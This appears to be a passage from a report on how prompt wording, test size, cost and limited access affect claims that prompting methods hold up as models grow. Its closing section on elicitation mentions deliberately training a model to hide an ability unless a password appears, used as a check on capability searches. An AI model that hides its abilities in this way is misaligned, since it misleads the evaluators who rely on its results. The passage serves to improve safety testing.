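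That experiment required careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see the relationship between size and loss. With 64 they could estimate it roughly, and with 256 accurately. The same problem can arise with prompts. A researcher who tries only one version of a method on each model may mistake the effect of a badly worded prompt for an effect of size.

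The equivalent for a prompting method is to measure scores with and without it on several model sizes from one family, using a few versions of the prompt each time. If the gain falls from 12 points to 7 and then to 3 as the models grow, the method may have no effect on the large model, or even harm it, although it helped every model in the test.

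## What a fair test requires, what it costs and who can run it

A test of whether a method still works on larger models should vary only the model's size.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Several sizes from one family | Taking an effect of better training data for an effect of size |
| The same post-training at every size | Taking a habit learned in post-training for an effect of size |
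| Every model with and without the method | Overlooking a shrinking gain because scores are rising |
| Many wordings | Taking a lucky wording for a good method |
| Repeated runs | Taking chance for a gain |
| Prompts chosen on separate questions | Counting the luck of the winning prompt as part of its score |

### How much wording and format change a score

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of few-shot prompts, keeping the same examples in the same order. One format might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on the same line, and another might use capitals, a dash or a line break. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points, which is more than many prompting methods add. The largest gap was 76 points, on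 the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity to prompt format. When one of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points, changing the format put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. How well a format worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another, so a researcher who uses a single format for every size may accidentally favour one of them. Averaging each model's results over the same random set of formats avoids this.

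Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of this sensitivity on the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities of the permitted answers or search the output for an exact phrase, so they can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and had another language model judge the answers. On a school science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the new scoring, but 12 scores that far apart cannot have so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

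Better scoring made the averages steadier, but individual answers still changed with the wording of the prompt. Human graders checked 50 questions per test and counted how often a model was right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12. This was true of 86% of the school science questions but only 52% of those in GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Wording therefore changed the outcome for almost half of the GPQA questions, though the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

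*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the Wharton group's first report, found that the effects of wording cancelled out across questions with GPT-4o too. The researchers asked each of the 198 GPQA questions 100 times, beginning with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The change moved the success rate on two questions by more than 60 percentage points, in opposite directions, but made no significant difference to the overall score. Advice based on a few memorable successes is therefore unreliable, even if those successes were real.

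The report also shows that a method's effect can depend on what counts as success. Without the instruction about answer format, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right most of the time did not change significantly.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that making models larger removes their sensitivity to wording. It ran eight models on six multiple-choice tests, changing the prompts in ways that left the correct answer the same. The figures are the average loss, in points, from the original prompt to the worst variation of each kind.

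| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added personas or remarks | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
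| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. The table supports this for typos, but the evidence is less clear for the other changes, since the larger Llama 3.1 loses far less than the smaller one to stray characters and added remarks. Llama 3.3, which is the same size as the larger Llama 3.1, loses even less, so training matters too. The figures also exaggerate the losses somewhat, because each is the worst of several single runs, some of which will have gone badly by chance.

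The rewording column is the most relevant to a test of prompting methods, and only GPT-5 loses more than 1.2 points there. The newest models may be even less sensitive to rewording. In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, models had to solve both the original and a reworded version of each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 lost some of their correct answers under this rule, while the latest and strongest models were less affected. Small differences between models are still unreliable. In the Brittlebench tests, a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

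The choice of examples can matter more than the choice of method. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that adding one example to the prompt seemed to raise accuracy on questions about videos by 16.1 points. With five different examples, accuracy ranged from 53% to 71%, and the average gain was 5.9 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Choosing prompts on separate questions

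Testing many wordings creates a new problem, because the highest score is usually partly luck. If a researcher tries 100 equally good prompts on 198 questions, and each score varies by about 2.9 points from run to run, the top-scoring prompt will look about 7 points better than it is. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

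In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many researchers had claimed to need only a few examples but had used many more to choose the prompt. They tested what happens when only the few examples are available. The models had to complete facts such as a person's place of birth, with about 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 types of fact. The nine models ranged from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion.

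The researchers tested two methods of choosing a prompt, giving each model five solved examples. In cross-validation, they hid each example in turn and measured how well the model predicted it from the other four. In the other method, the model predicted each example from those before it. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and their gain over an average prompt was only 20 to 40% of the best prompt's gain.

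Choosing a prompt also became riskier as models grew. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess, and about one time in twenty the chosen prompt did about 40% worse than average. Perez and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more questions to choose a prompt well. If so, a researcher who puts the same small effort into every model size may give the largest model a prompt that falls further short of its best one, and then conclude that the method has stopped working.

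These were base models from 2019 and 2020, and five examples are very few. Someone with several hundred labelled questions can choose far more reliably. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 variations, found that prompts with higher average scores also had scores that varied less when their style changed.

### How many questions a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the number of questions before running a test. For two conditions *A* and *B*, such as a model with and without a method, the formula is

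*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, *ω*² measures how much the true difference varies from question to question, *σ*² measures how much the answers to one question vary between runs, and *K* is the number of runs. The first bracket depends on the risk of error the researcher accepts. Its square is about 8 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% "power").

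If each condition uses its own questions and a model gets a share *p* of them right, the formula reduces to roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Detecting a two-point change in the score of a model that scores 90% takes 16 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² = 3,600 questions per condition. For a model that scores 50%, it takes 10,000.

Using the same questions in both conditions greatly reduces noise, because only the questions whose outcome changes add to it. If a method corrects 4% of the answers and makes 2% wrong, about 1,200 questions are enough to detect the gain. Testing whether a result holds for more than one wording, or comparing gains at two model sizes, requires more questions. The table's figures are based on a gain that varies between wordings with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

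| What the researcher wants to detect | Wordings | Questions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of two points, with separate questions for each condition | 1 | 3,600 |
| The same gain, with the same questions in both conditions | 1 | 1,200 |
| The same gain for wordings in general | 20 | 2,000 |
| A difference of two points between the gains on two models | 40 | 4,000 |

The last row applies to claims about scale. Each of the two gains has its own error, so their difference is harder to measure than either gain. With only ten wordings, no number of questions would be enough, because variation between wordings alone would exceed the permitted error.

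Few standard tests are this large. Using assumed figures, Miller calculates that a test with 198 questions, the size of the GPQA set, can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 with ten, and that even unlimited runs would leave the limit at 6.6. Results from two prompts on one model probably agree more closely than those from the two models in his example, which would lower these limits. The Wharton group's later test on those questions found no significant benefit from step-by-step prompting for GPT-4o-mini, but even with lower limits, the measured gain of 4.4 points may well have been real.

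Repeated runs are still worthwhile up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing conditions question by question and averaging several runs can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. Lowering the temperature also reduces noise, but it is a poor substitute because it changes the system being measured. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will always get it right at zero, and one that does so 40% of the time will always get it wrong.

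Writing variations of existing questions doesn't help much either. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates, because a model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve the others.

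Published results often take too little account of all this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Reducing the true errors to the reported size would take roughly three to six times as many questions. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

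### What the experiment would cost

The price of a test depends mostly on how much the model writes. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The estimates below assume 4,000 questions, each run three times with a 300-token prompt. The last column covers five methods and a baseline on four model sizes.

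| Length of each answer | Cost per answer | One method and a baseline, one model | Five methods and a baseline, four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | $0.003 | $67 | $806 |
| 500 tokens | $0.022 | $538 | $6,451 |
| 10,000 tokens | $0.402 | $9,658 | $115,891 |

These figures use Fable's price for every model size, so they overstate the cost of the smaller models. They also cover only one task, and a general conclusion would need many because a method's effect varies so much between tasks. Long prompts add to the cost too. A prompt with 80,000 tokens of examples costs $0.64 each time, unless the program can reuse a stored copy at a discount.

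A student can afford to run a test with short answers, while a broad test of reasoning models could cost more than a million dollars. That difference probably affects which questions researchers study, because finding out how a prompt's layout changes a one-word answer costs much less than finding out how a method changes ten pages of reasoning.

Careful design can save money. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 prompt formats on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average. Their program tried each format on a few questions at a time, then gave more questions to the formats that looked best, and then to the worst. It used few questions on the formats in between, which do not affect the range from best to worst.

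Researchers in several studies describe the compromises they made to save money. The 2023 flipped-label tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset, which gave a single score near 50% a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers were looking for broad patterns, so they reasoned that more datasets and models would be more useful than more questions. That was sensible for effects as large as theirs, but 100 questions would be too few to detect a gain of two or three points. They also left the InstructGPT models and the largest GPT-3 model out of the experiment that varied the number of examples, because it required too many runs.

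Rudyk and colleagues, who measured how prompting techniques age, chose their models partly by cost. They also wanted models trained before their test problems appeared in February 2024, so that the models were less likely to have seen the answers. As a result, their August 2026 study contains no model released after 2024.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which they say many evaluators do because their computing resources are limited. They ran each condition only once, so they could not separate the effect of a changed prompt from ordinary variation between runs. The study still took more than 1,800 runs and about 300 hours of processor time for the open-weight models.

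### What money cannot buy

An outside researcher cannot run the ideal experiment on the leading commercial models at any price. The developers generally do not publish parameter counts. A developer's price list may indicate how its current models rank by size, but not whether they differ only in size.

Base models are also missing. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not measure the effect of instruction tuning with OpenAI's models because they did not know whether InstructGPT and GPT-3 shared a base model. They worked with Google, so they were able to use Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version instead.

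Some services return only text and hide the token probabilities. When a model answers with a single token, testers who can see these probabilities can use that of the correct token as the score, which removes the randomness of sampling. In an example by Miller, this reduces the variance of the score by two-thirds, while asking each question six times reduces it by five-ninths. When a developer fixes the temperature, testers also can't run experiments that vary it.

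Companies can also retire a commercial model during a study. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions in June and July 2026. Before the final test, Google retired the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the test left out 3.5 Flash. A researcher who did not notice such a change would attribute the new model's answers to the old one. Nobody outside the company can check whether an old method worked on a retired model.

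Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because anyone can keep a copy, read the probabilities and see the number of parameters. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A finding about today's best open-weight model may therefore be good evidence about the commercial models of a few months earlier, although their training differs.

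Running the largest open-weight models still requires expensive hardware. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US project led by Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models so that researchers can examine and alter their internal calculations remotely, without owning the hardware. It cannot offer this access for models whose developers keep the parameters secret.

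A few outside organisations have begun to get closer access to commercial models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can redact confidential material from what the evaluators publish. The agreements are meant for assessing safety, and they don't directly help a university group that wants to compare prompting methods across model sizes.

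The developers themselves have everything the experiment needs, including matched models of several sizes like those in Anthropic's 2023 study of moral self-correction.

### Failed prompts and missing abilities

Elicitation is the search for prompts, settings and tools that bring out what a model can do. It matters most when someone wants to know whether a model *can* do something, such as help to carry out a cyberattack. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

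If 2% of reasonable prompts bring out an ability, a tester who tries ten at random has an 82% chance of missing it, and one who tries 100 still has a 13% chance. Thousands of users will try many more, so a safety test with one standard prompt can make a model look safer than it is.

The set-up of a test can greatly change a model's score. In ARC-AGI-3, models must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026. Anyone who saw only the first score could have concluded that nearly a third of the test was too hard for the model.

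The two scores also make it hard to say which company's model is better. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, ahead of Astra. Comparing that with Astra's 100% would be unfair, because Fable did not have the same adaptation. Comparing the two models' standard scores is fair in one sense, but the difference may partly reflect which model suits that set-up.

Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that a language model cannot be tested "in isolation", because it supplies only probabilities and needs a prompt and a sampling method to produce answers that can be scored. They compare this to measuring a program's speed, which always involves particular hardware. In their view, a better result from a better prompt is a real capability of the combined system, and the main fault of current practice is too little optimisation.

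They also separate prompt *engineering*, the search for whatever works on one model and task, from prompt *science*, which uses prompts to test general claims. The claim that asking for steps improves scores on maths tests belongs to prompt science, because an experiment can show it to be false. On this view, even sensitivity to wording is useful, because when a change that should not matter affects the results, researchers learn something about how the model processes prompts.

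Holtzman and Tan respond to the objection that prompting results don't carry over between models by arguing that the most important ones do, such as in-context learning and chain-of-thought, which have held across model families at large enough scale. They are right about the underlying abilities, but the advice built on them, such as asking for steps that a model now writes anyway, has held up less well. They recommend testing a claim on each new model to tell general findings from those peculiar to one model, but this is also the step that cost and lack of access most often prevent.

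Critics of unlimited optimisation argue that someone who can keep changing the prompt until the score rises can make almost any model or method look good, much as a scientist can try many analyses and report the one that worked. Scores then depend on effort as well as ability, and a company with a large budget will usually win. The dispute over min-p sampling was largely about this problem.

Both concerns are legitimate, but they apply to different kinds of testing. A safety tester who wants to know the most a model can do should try many prompts. A researcher comparing two methods or two models should try the same number of prompts with each, and choose the best ones using questions that are left out of the final comparison. A plot of the best score against the number of prompts tried is useful for both, because it allows comparisons at equal effort and shows whether trying more prompts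 still helps.

The tester also needs to measure how complete the search was. One option, used by Perez and colleagues, is to calculate how much of the difference in performance between an average prompt and the best known prompt a selection method recovers. However, the best known prompt may not be the best possible. A stricter check is to train a model to hide a known ability by performing badly unless the prompt contains a password, then measure how much of the ability a search without the password brings out. If the search fails on this model, its failure to find an ability in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.
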